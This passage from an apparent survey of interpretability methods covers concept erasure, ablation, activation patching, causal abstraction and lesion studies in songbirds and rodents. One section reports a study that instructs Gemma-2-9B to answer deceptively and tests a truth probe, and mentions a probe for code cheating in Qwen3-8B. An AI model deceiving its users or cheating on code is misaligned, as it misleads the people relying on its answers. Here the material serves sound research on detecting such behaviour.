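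A label has one of 41 values, far too few to identify a word among the thousands in BERT's vocabulary. So even after INLP, the activation must still have contained most of the information that identified the word, in a form the original output layer couldn't use. Part of the recovery may come from the retraining rather than the labels. Retraining with shuffled labels, similar to the control tasks used for probes, would show how much.

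The pattern of errors is perhaps better evidence that the property itself matters. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and erased coarse parts of speech, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Removing random directions left determiners at 84% and conjunctions at 73%. Among 12,700 places for determiners, conjunctions and punctuation, BERT predicted a noun or verb in 200 before the erasure and 3,982 after it. General damage would be unlikely to harm predictions of conjunctions so much more than predictions of nouns, but a model without information about which kind of word came next would make these mistakes. The rerun with LEACE showed a similar pattern, though apparently from few examples.

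### Erasing at one layer or at every layer

The erasure method can also change where a property seems to matter. *LEACE* describes an experiment that erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it was slight until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. INLP removed 360 independent dimensions and LEACE removed 17, so the peak at layer 6 probably reflects general damage rather than the loss of part-of-speech information.

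Even if a property is perfectly erased at one layer, later layers can recover it from the surrounding words. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A small effect on the output therefore doesn't show that the model never relied on the property, because the model may have recovered it or compensated in another way.

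*Concept scrubbing* is meant to prevent this. The researcher fits LEACE at the first layer, passes the altered activations to the second, fits LEACE again there, and repeats this through the last layer. Scrubbing parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an older method that changes the activations more, raised it to 3.24, which would have made parts of speech look far more important.

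The results for another family of models, Pythia, are harder to interpret. Scrubbing raised the largest model's error from 0.62 to 3.20. A predictor that uses only how common each word is, and ignores context, has an error of 2.66. Losing information about parts of speech shouldn't make a model worse than that, so some of the damage must be spoofing, even with the gentlest linear eraser available.

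### Completeness and selectivity

An erasure can fail by leaving some of the property behind or by damaging other properties. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure the first failure as a lack of *completeness* and the second as a lack of *selectivity*. They use sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". The erasure should remove the number of the subject (singular here) without changing the number of the nearest noun, "keys".

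They train fresh probes, independent of the intervention, to read both properties before and after. An erasure of a property with k values should leave the probe for it undecided, with equal probability on every value, so its completeness is

c = 1 − (k/(k − 1))·δ

where δ is the total variation distance between the probe's probabilities and equal ones. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 90%, δ is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. Selectivity measures how little the probe for the other property changes, on the same scale from 0 to 1. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity.

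At BERT's final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes each activation to the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72, and it made BERT choose the wrong verb form nearly every time. Gradient-based methods also scored well for completeness (0.73 to 0.89), but they changed more information unrelated to the target, with selectivity of about 0.4. No method was reliable at every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, and its new method, HDMI, achieved perfect completeness on several tests.

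Canby and colleagues infer that erasing a property may be a poor way to test whether a model uses it. They point out that every English noun is either singular or plural, so no sentence produces the activation that erasing number is meant to create. The fresh probes were never trained on such an activation, so their outputs for it may be unreliable.

That explanation also weakens the evidence against erasure. Suppose that after an erasure the probe gives "singular" a probability of 90% for every sentence. The erasure is perfect in the sense that the probe's output no longer carries any information about the subject, but completeness is only 0.2. INLP's low score may therefore overstate how much of the property it leaves behind. Canby and colleagues didn't test LEACE. The advantage of changing "singular" to "plural" is better supported, because the model has processed both before.

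Selectivity can also mean that removing what a task needs harms that task more than it harms others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five language models and set each circuit to zero. For most tasks, this did more damage than the usual control, which is to remove a random set with the same size and mix of components. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. The average difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with a second. The conclusions held with mean ablation.

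Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main components of a layer) share most of their parts across tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific. Removing random parts for comparison can't reveal this problem, because a part that every task needs will always matter more than an average part. To show that a signal serves one behaviour in particular, researchers should also remove signals that matter for other behaviours.

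### Which features of a truth probe matter

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used removal to examine the parts of a probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. At layer 20, a published truth probe separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. The parts they could remove were the features of a sparse autoencoder, which had 16,384 of them.

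They ranked these features in two ways. The first score is |w·d_i|, where w is the probe's direction and d_i is the vector that feature i adds to the activation. It is high for features that point along the probe's direction. The second is the average size of the gradient

|∂M/∂f_i|, with M = logit(True) − logit(False)

where f_i is the feature's strength. It is high for features to which the model's answer is sensitive. The rankings had little in common. Of the top 100 features in each, 12 appeared in both, which is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

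The researchers then subtracted sets of features from the activation, each in proportion to its strength, and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 *shared* features (those that ranked high on both lists) flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of *probe-only* features flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Gemma still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removal hadn't made it incoherent.

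We should expect much of the gap between shared and probe-only features because of how the researchers chose them. Removing a feature of strength f_i changes M by roughly −f_i·∂M/∂f_i, so they had picked the shared features partly for their predicted effect on the answer and left the probe-only features out of that group because they lacked one. The gap was also smaller on a held-out half of the data, 12.2% against 8.5%. A fairer test compares the shared features with other sets of 16 features based on only one kind of information.

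| Features removed (16 in each set) | Uses the answer's gradient? | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | No | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Shared | Yes | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | No | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | Yes | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | No | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The gradient alone doesn't explain the shared features' effect, because the features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers. Combining the two rankings helped, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because it selects features that are both active and aligned with the probe. But neither score accounts for how active a feature is, so the reason remains unclear.

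The set in the first row did best, although its selection made no use of the gradient. Tiwari and colleagues found it by training a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's reading from as few features as possible, a method that takes account of how strongly each feature fires. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, hardly more than removing those 16 features did. So the model does use the direction that this probe reads, although the paper's title might suggest that the signal is decodable but unused. The features that contribute most to the reading are good candidates for the ones that matter. The experiment is evidence against ranking features only by their angle to the probe, and Tiwari and colleagues limit the failure to rankings that ignore how strongly features fire.

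In a sample of 800 statements, Gemma answered "True" to 710 before any removal. If removing a set of features pushed every answer towards "True", it could flip at most the other 90, or 11%, however strong the effect. Removing shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal made Gemma favour "False" without making it more honest. Removing some of the features that seem inert may have pushed answers towards "True". The average signed change in M would show this better than the share of flipped answers.

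The 1% for random features is also a weak baseline. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 random ones usually removes almost nothing. Doing so barely changed Gemma's output probabilities. A better comparison would use random features that fire about as often and as strongly as the ones being tested.

A second experiment by Tiwari and colleagues shows why researchers should check the autoencoder before they interpret a removal. They tried the same method on a Qwen3-8B probe for cheating in computer code. The autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's reading, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its classifications when it was applied to the reconstruction, but almost none when it was applied to the real activation. Even if the model's behaviour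 had stayed the same after the removal, this wouldn't have shown that the signal was unused, because most of it was still in place.

An average over inputs can also hide variation in the effects of removing a feature. In a balanced sample, removing the 16 shared features flipped 24% of Gemma's answers to affirmative statements about Spanish–English translations, but none of its answers to affirmative statements about which class an animal belongs to. When the animal statements were negated, it flipped 14%. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in the smaller Gemma-2-2B by removing one feature at a time in many contexts and recording the change in the score of every possible next word. They measured each change from the reconstructed activation, not the original, to keep the autoencoder's errors out of the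 comparison.

Few features had the same effect in every prompt. The effects of features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, tended to vary along a handful of directions. Features for copying a word from earlier in the prompt, or applying a rule given there, had scattered effects. This makes sense because when copying fails, the word the model should have copied becomes less likely, and that word differs from prompt to prompt. Averaging these changes may largely cancel them out, so a feature that the model relies on in every prompt can look like a byproduct.

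## Swapping signals between runs with activation patching

Activation patching, like resample ablation, replaces a signal with its value from another run. The researcher picks an input for that run that differs from the original in a single respect, rather than a random one, to test whether a component carries that difference.

### A worked example

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the method with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To test whether some component C helps supply the city, a researcher would:

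1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run) and store C's activation.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" (the contrasting run) and record the output.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again with the stored activation in place of C's own, and let the model compute everything after C as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from Rome towards Paris.

The logits in this table are made-up numbers for illustration.

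| Run | Paris | Rome | Difference (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Colosseum | 5 | 11 | −6 |
| Colosseum, with C from the Eiffel Tower run | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Eiffel Tower, with C from the Colosseum run | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Researchers usually report the effect as a share of the gap between the two ordinary runs:

effect = (D_patched − D_contrasting) / (D_clean − D_contrasting)

For the third row, this is (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.5. For the swap in the other direction, the effect is the share of the gap that the clean run loses, which is (4 − 3) / 10 = 0.1.

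Copying C's clean value into the contrasting run tests sufficiency. Everything else in that run comes from the Colosseum prompt, so any shift towards Paris is due to C. Copying C's value from the Colosseum run into the clean run tests necessity, because everything else there still favours Paris. These numbers would suggest that C can supply half of the answer but is hardly necessary, perhaps because another component carries the same information. The opposite pattern would suggest that C works only together with something the contrasting run lacks.

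The result also depends on how the researcher measures the output. Measured by accuracy, C has no effect on the Colosseum run, because the model still answers "Rome". If we count only the two cities, the probability of Paris rises from 0.2% to 27%, compared with 98% in the clean run. C therefore recovers about 27% of the gap in probability and about 50% of the gap in logits.

The choice of contrasting input matters as much. Both prompts here are about landmarks and call for a city, so the swap can't detect components that supply either fact. Adding random noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" instead may destroy that information too, and more components will then seem important. Noise can also put the model in a state that no real sentence produces. Zhang and Nanda systematically compared these choices in an early study of the method and found that the choices could change which components seemed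 important. They generally preferred replacing words to adding noise, and logit differences to probabilities.

### Causal tracing and the editing dispute

The best-known early use of the method to study how models recall facts was *causal tracing*, by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022). They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored one internal state at a time from the clean run and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject, had large effects. Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLP blocks there store facts about the subject, and showed that changing the weights of one such block could change the model's answer.

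If the middle layers store the facts, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effects. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this by editing different layers and found that a layer's tracing effect barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Makelov and colleagues cite the study's finding that edits can succeed even in weights that supposedly don't contain the fact.

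The two results seem to conflict only if we assume that they measure the same thing. Tracing measures whether a state in the unedited model carries enough information to bring back the answer after the subject has become unreadable. Editing measures whether new weights can force a new answer. The edit is a *rank-one* change to a weight matrix W, which in a simplified form is

W′ = W + δuᵀ / ‖u‖²

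Here u is the activation that the matrix receives on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and δ is any vector the editor chooses. The edit changes the block's output on that prompt from Wu to Wu + δ. If adding δ causes later layers to produce "Rome", the edit works, whether or not the block contributed to the original answer. Editing is therefore closer to steering the network than to finding where it stores a fact.

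Tracing doesn't establish storage either, because a state can restore the answer by passing on what earlier layers computed. But it does at least test information the model had before anyone changed it. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping a single direction in an MLP block has roughly the same effect as some rank-one edit, and they suspect that both can work through a route the model doesn't normally use.

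### Patching along one direction

Swapping a whole component transfers every feature that it carries. To test one feature, researchers swap only the part of the activation that lies along a direction v of length 1:

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

This gives the activation h_B the value that h_A has along v, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For the swap to change the output, the two runs must differ along v, and later layers must respond to movement along v. Makelov and colleagues identified the problem that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One is *disconnected*, meaning the runs differ along it but later layers don't respond to it. The other is *dormant*, meaning later layers would respond to movement along it but the activations never vary along it on the inputs in question.

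Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

Here h1 is disconnected, h2 is dormant, and h3 carries the input to the output. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and swap in values from a run on x = 5. Swapping h3 changes the output to 5. Swapping h1 or h2 doesn't change the output, because h1's weight is zero and h2 is 0 in both runs.

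We can also swap along the direction halfway between the two useless units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The runs differ along v by 4/√2, so the swap adds (4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0) to the activation. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h3 would give the same output, but here h3 keeps its old value and the output changes because the difference in h1 has switched on h2.

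The swap sets h2 to 2, although h2 is always 0 in ordinary runs. The value along v was taken from a real run to keep the test natural, and the network does produce that value when x = 5. But swapping only part of an activation can combine ordinary parts into an activation that never occurs in ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to choose the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups, but the original circuit analysis had found no significant contribution from it. The researchers used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that swapping along it has the desired effect. They trained one direction in this MLP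 block and another in the residual stream just after it.

In the table, a removal of 100% means that the swap eliminated the model's average bias toward the correct name, and a higher value means that the average bias shifted toward the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Logit difference removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
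| The part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Swapping everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, yet swapping one direction within it removed nearly half of the model's preference. The MLP compresses 3,072 values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output, which leaves plenty of room for disconnected directions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This reduced the model's preference even more. A random block can't have learned where the names were, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that the trained block had learned it.

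### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the group that developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that what Makelov et al. call illusions are ordinary facts about how networks represent information, and that the original test for an illusion would also reject good directions. The test discards the part of v that has no effect on later computation and swaps along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory.

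Wu and colleagues applied this test to the three-unit network's h3, which both sides regard as genuine. The part of h3 that affects the output is the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. But the swap formula requires a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Makelov's code rescales it. Rescaling removes the shortfall, because swapping along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the shortfall larger.

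After rescaling, h3 passes the test, but so does the supposedly illusory direction, because its effective part differs from h3's only in length. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so the test can't distinguish between any two candidates that have some effect.

The more general objection is that the choice of axes in the example is arbitrary. We can write the network's output as y = x − x + x, where the first term comes from v, the second from (1, −1, 0)/√2, and the third from h3. Swapping along v changes the first term to x′, so the output becomes x′ − x + x = x′. Makelov and colleagues concede that if we rotate the hidden layer, v can serve as the genuine direction and the other two as the disconnected and dormant pair. They reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components, which is much harder to justify.

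Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They are right that an intervention that lowers the probability of a name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. But GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that the real circuit spreads the signal over several components, so one component that removes half of the difference would matter even if it flipped few answers alone.

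The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other run's answer for that pair, and it probably wouldn't work for any other.

The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search for the position signal, they flipped about 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% by intervening on the MLP. The groups disagree about whether we can learn anything about how the network works from an effect that depends on an unusual combination of activations. If we want to know what GPT-2 normally uses, the failure of the full MLP swap seems to be good evidence against the trained direction, though not conclusive, since the MLP could carry two real signals that cancel.

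### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with the whole component into a general check. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states, and let w be the gradient of the output measure. For small changes, swapping along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

e(d) = (w·d)(Δ·d)

If we divide the space into directions at right angles to each other, their effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of swapping the whole state. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole swap only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. In the three-unit network, the whole swap changes the output by 4, and the three effects are 4, −4 and 4.

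When w and Δ point in different directions, the largest effect comes from the direction halfway between them. If the angle between them is θ, this maximum is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole swap. At 45 degrees this is about 1.2, and at 80 degrees it is about 3.4. Training that rewards larger effects will therefore tend to find this halfway direction, even if the network's own signal lies along Δ.

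Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses in practice. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged movie reviews, swapping a DAS-trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Inside the networks, trained directions also had effects at some places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole swap instead of maximising its own.

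By this standard, even the direction in GPT-2's residual stream that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has an inflated score, since patching it removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole residual stream removed only 123.6%. The direction may still be the right one, because they also checked it by other means, and a direction they derived from the attention heads' gradients, without training on the output, removed 111.5%. But a larger effect alone isn't a good reason to prefer one direction to another.

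### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also use swaps to test a complete account of how a network solves a task, an approach based on the theory of *causal abstraction*. They write down an algorithm with named variables, propose which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and check whether swapping a variable's value in the algorithm has the same effect as swapping the corresponding signal in the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains the theory with a task used to study abstract thought in children and animals.

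The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm sets B1 to 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, sets B2 the same way for the second pair, and answers "yes" if B1 = B2. Suppose the base input is two diamonds and two smiling faces. Both variables are 1, so the answer is "yes". In the source input, the first pair is a diamond and a square, so B1 = 0. If we copy this B1 into the base run, the algorithm compares 0 with 1 and answers "no".

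The researcher makes the same swap in the network, using the activations she thinks correspond to B1, and checks whether the network also answers "no". She repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. This test is stricter than checking whether a swap changes the output, because the algorithm predicts the answer after each swap, including when the answer should stay the same.

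A variable may not correspond to any particular set of neurons. DAS therefore looks for k directions at right angles, the columns of a matrix P, and swaps everything that lies along them:

h_patched = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

With k = 1, this is the formula for patching along v. Gradient descent adjusts P to make the patched network give the algorithm's answers, while the network's weights stay fixed. In a network that had learned the task with the pairs, researchers couldn't match the algorithm to groups of neurons, but they could after rotating the hidden layer this way.

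A good match supports the claim that the algorithm predicts how the network responds to these interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect match between two systems under corresponding interventions doesn't show where each variable is unless the researcher also specifies which parts of the network correspond to it.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

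The definition of causal abstraction allows ways of rearranging activations that are more complicated than a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without any restriction on this rearrangement, called the *alignment map*, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the task. They assume that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

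Roughly, the theorem holds because a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm itself. The activations identify the input, so the map can calculate the algorithm's variables from them. After the swap, it can output an activation that makes the network produce the answer the algorithm requires. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, even if it computes the answer in an entirely different way.

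On sentences with an indirect object, a trained nonlinear map matched an algorithm to Pythia language models with 100% accuracy even when the models' weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect agreement throughout training. With rotations, agreement followed the model's real ability much more closely. Probes have a similar problem, because a powerful classifier can learn a task that the network hasn't.

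Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that a physical system implements almost any computation if "implements" is defined loosely enough. They think it is fine for "implementing" an algorithm to mean little, because we can also require a good explanation to predict what happens on new inputs. If a child really compares pairs by the algorithm above, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, as long as she can tell them apart.

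Results from the original paper support this answer. The map had looked perfect on familiar names, but its accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it hadn't been trained on. This doesn't fully settle the question, because the map did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, and there is no rule for how different the test inputs have to be.

### Spurious matches with simple maps

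Another response is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the most extreme cases, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that it isn't enough. They looked for matches with algorithms that a model almost certainly doesn't follow. One makes the verb plural if the subject is feminine and singular if it is masculine, so "the woman next to the counter" would be followed by "are".

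A linear map can make an unused signal seem to control the output. For example, let g be the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and let n be its number. Suppose the verb depends only on n, with negative values giving "is" and positive ones "are". Both "the man" and "the woman" have n = −1. We can describe each activation by g and n − g instead of g and n. For "the man", n − g = 0. If we swap in g = +1 from "the woman" and hold n − g at 0, n becomes +1 and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb only because the new coordinates tie it to number.

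The researchers call this a *parasite feature*, in which the map combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that steers the output. They found this one in Pythia-1B with a map that applies a rotation and then an arbitrary invertible linear transformation to two of the coordinates. Makelov and colleagues' example is a special case in which the steering direction is dormant and the other direction is disconnected. In general, the network may use both directions for different purposes.

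No researcher would believe the gender algorithm, so the second case is more worrying. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, and the MIB benchmark includes an algorithm with a variable for this carry. If we copy the "no carry" value from a run on 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers couldn't find the variable with a rotation alone, but they could with the slightly more flexible map.

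Sutter and colleagues then moved prompts around the two-dimensional space that the map had selected and recorded the answers. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving in a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. The two directions lined up in a comparison case where the map had found the real link between a singular or plural subject and its verb. When the researchers removed the two dimensions from the model, Llama still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. A variable that controls carrying should matter much more, though other parts of the model could have compensated.

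This case is less clear than the gender one, since a model that can add must handle carrying somehow, and a carry should change the tens digit. But the researchers also managed to train maps in which the carry changed the answer by amounts other than 10, so the match with 10 is much weaker evidence. Other studies could easily add a similar control. After finding a map for the algorithm she thinks the model uses, a researcher can train equally flexible maps for a few absurd algorithms and see how well they do.

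### Recent uses

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, used swaps to investigate why speech models are bad at naming a speaker's emotion. Across five models and two sets of recordings, the models chose the correct emotion from four options 47.4% of the time. A linear probe on the activation from which they produced the answer reached 75.2%. Part of the gap arose because the models made poor use of their own scores for the four options, and a simple correction to the scores improved every result. But for Phi-4-MM, the worst case, even the best linear rule based on those scores was right only 35.4% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the probe.

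The rest of the information must lie outside the directions that the output layer uses to score the options. To see whether this information still influenced the answers, Peng and Nuchged took pairs of recordings in which one speaker said the same words with different emotions. They swapped each pair's activations along three sets of four directions: those the output layer uses, others from which emotion was especially easy to decode, and random ones. Swapping the easily decoded directions usually had little effect on the answer, even though the probe could also decode emotion from them in new speakers.

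At the very end of the network, the weak effect would follow from the algebra, because those directions can't directly change the options' relative scores. Peng and Nuchged made the swap at an earlier layer, and later layers could still have moved the information into the output directions, so the weak effect is informative. But it applies only to the four directions they selected. The models might use emotional information that lies elsewhere, or use these directions together with others that the swap left unchanged.

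A swap is especially useful when two theories predict different answers. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave models two statements, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", to study how they represent the first relationship. One theory is that the model attaches the label "has mother Alice" to Beth. Another is that it represents the family's structure without names and then assigns a name to each place in it.

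They ran the same model on a second family, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They then replaced the activations at the first mention of Beth with those for Eve, at every layer. If Eve's activations contain the label "has mother Daisy", the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother. If the activations instead mark Eve's place in a structure, the model should put Eve in Beth's place, as Alice's daughter. The models answered as if Eve's mother were Alice and her daughter were Carol.

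The pattern held across the 14 kinds of relationship and 11 models that Qin and colleagues tested, as long as the model could do the reasoning. The models had between about 600 million and 70 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues also used one name to estimate how activations differ between two places in the family, then added this difference to or subtracted it from the activations for other names. The models then behaved as if two people had exchanged places, which suggests that an activation is roughly the sum of a part for the name and a part for the place.

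The first of these swaps is hard to explain as a product of training, because the researchers copied complete activations rather than searching for a direction that gave the result they wanted. Unlike in the Eiffel Tower example, they held the other activations for the two statements at their original values instead of letting the model recompute them after the swap. The experiment therefore tests what the model can retrieve from stored activations. It doesn't show how the model would have represented Carol if Eve's activations had been in place while it processed the second statement.

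## When the system compensates for the test or is damaged by it

Tests that remove, add or swap a signal measure how a system behaves after an intervention, but researchers mostly want to know how it works without one. If another part of the system takes over when a signal is removed, the test can miss that the system normally uses that signal. The intervention may also damage other parts of the system, which can make an unused signal appear to matter.

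### A network with a backup unit

In the original two-unit network, h1 and h2 both copy an input x of +1 or −1, and the output is 2h1. Suppose we add a third unit, h3 = x, that contributes only when h1 is silent:

y = 2h1 + 2h3 if h1 = 0

y = 2h1 otherwise

In normal running h1 is never zero, so it alone determines the output.

| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 2x |
| h1 := 0 | 2x |
| h1 := −x | −2x |
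| h3 := 0, or h3 := −x | 2x |
| h1 := 0 and h3 := 0 | 0 |
| h1 := 0 and h3 := −x | −2x |
| h2 := any value | 2x |

As in the earlier network where h2 was the backup, h1 looks unused when it is set to zero (its mean), but reversing it shows that the network uses it. The two tests differ because the backup responds only when h1 is missing, not when it is wrong.

Removing either h1 or h3 alone has no effect, but removing both brings the output to 0, so each can produce the output without the other. The removals don't show which one normally produces it, but reversing h3 has no effect while h1 is working, so h1 normally does.

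A different network illustrates the opposite error. Suppose h2 = 10 + x, and the output is 2h1 when h2 is above 5 and 0 otherwise. Normally h2 is either 9 or 11, and switching it between these values doesn't affect the output, but zeroing it makes the output 0. The network works only when h2 is above 5, but it gets no information about the input from h2.

### Birdsong after silencing and after lesions

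Something similar seems to happen in zebra finches. A brain region called Nif sends excitatory input to another called HVC, which researchers believe sets the timing of the song. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced Nif in five birds with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose had no effect when injected 0.3 to 0.5 mm above Nif, closer to HVC, so the degraded songs probably weren't caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

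When Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds' songs were close to normal when they started singing again two days later. The birds hadn't sung in between, so they couldn't have relearned their songs by practice. Without this experiment, a researcher might conclude from the earlier result alone that Nif stores part of the song.

To find out what changed during those two days, the researchers lesioned Nif on one side while recording from HVC. The lesion destroyed more than 80% of Nif in 4 of 11 birds. HVC's spontaneous activity dropped sharply, then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were degraded, but singing was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during song was back to normal by the third. HVC's activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif, so it is less likely that the electric current used for the lesion caused the change.

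In the researchers' simulation, losing Nif's input left many HVC neurons too far below their firing threshold, so activity often stopped partway through a song. The song recovered as the neurons gradually adjusted their thresholds. Soon after the lesion, the birds sang more slowly and ended songs early, as the simulation predicted.

Otchy and colleagues call a circuit *permissive* if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and *instructive* if it contributes information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. They think Nif is permissive for adult song, like h2 in the last network. A later paper, *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, used light to disturb Nif's axon terminals in HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time while four birds sang, and found no significant change in the song. This fits their view, since we'd expect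 it if HVC needs Nif's steady input but not its moment-to-moment signal, though the disturbance may also have been too weak to matter.

Otchy and colleagues found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex severely impaired the skill in five rats, yet rats that had lost much more of their motor cortex performed normally when tested 5 to 10 days later. One rat went through both procedures and showed the same contrast.

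The lesion results could also be misleading if another region took over Nif's role during recovery. That seems unlikely, because each bird recovered its own song without practice, and it is hard to see how another region would have learned it. But a lesion usually gives the system more time to compensate than a drug does, so neither method is always safer.

### A decision area that monkeys could do without

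The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) had seemed a likely place for monkeys to make simple visual decisions. When a monkey judges which way a pattern is moving, LIP neurons gradually raise or lower their firing as the evidence builds up. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested whether two monkeys needed this activity to judge the motion, and compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to the direction of motion.

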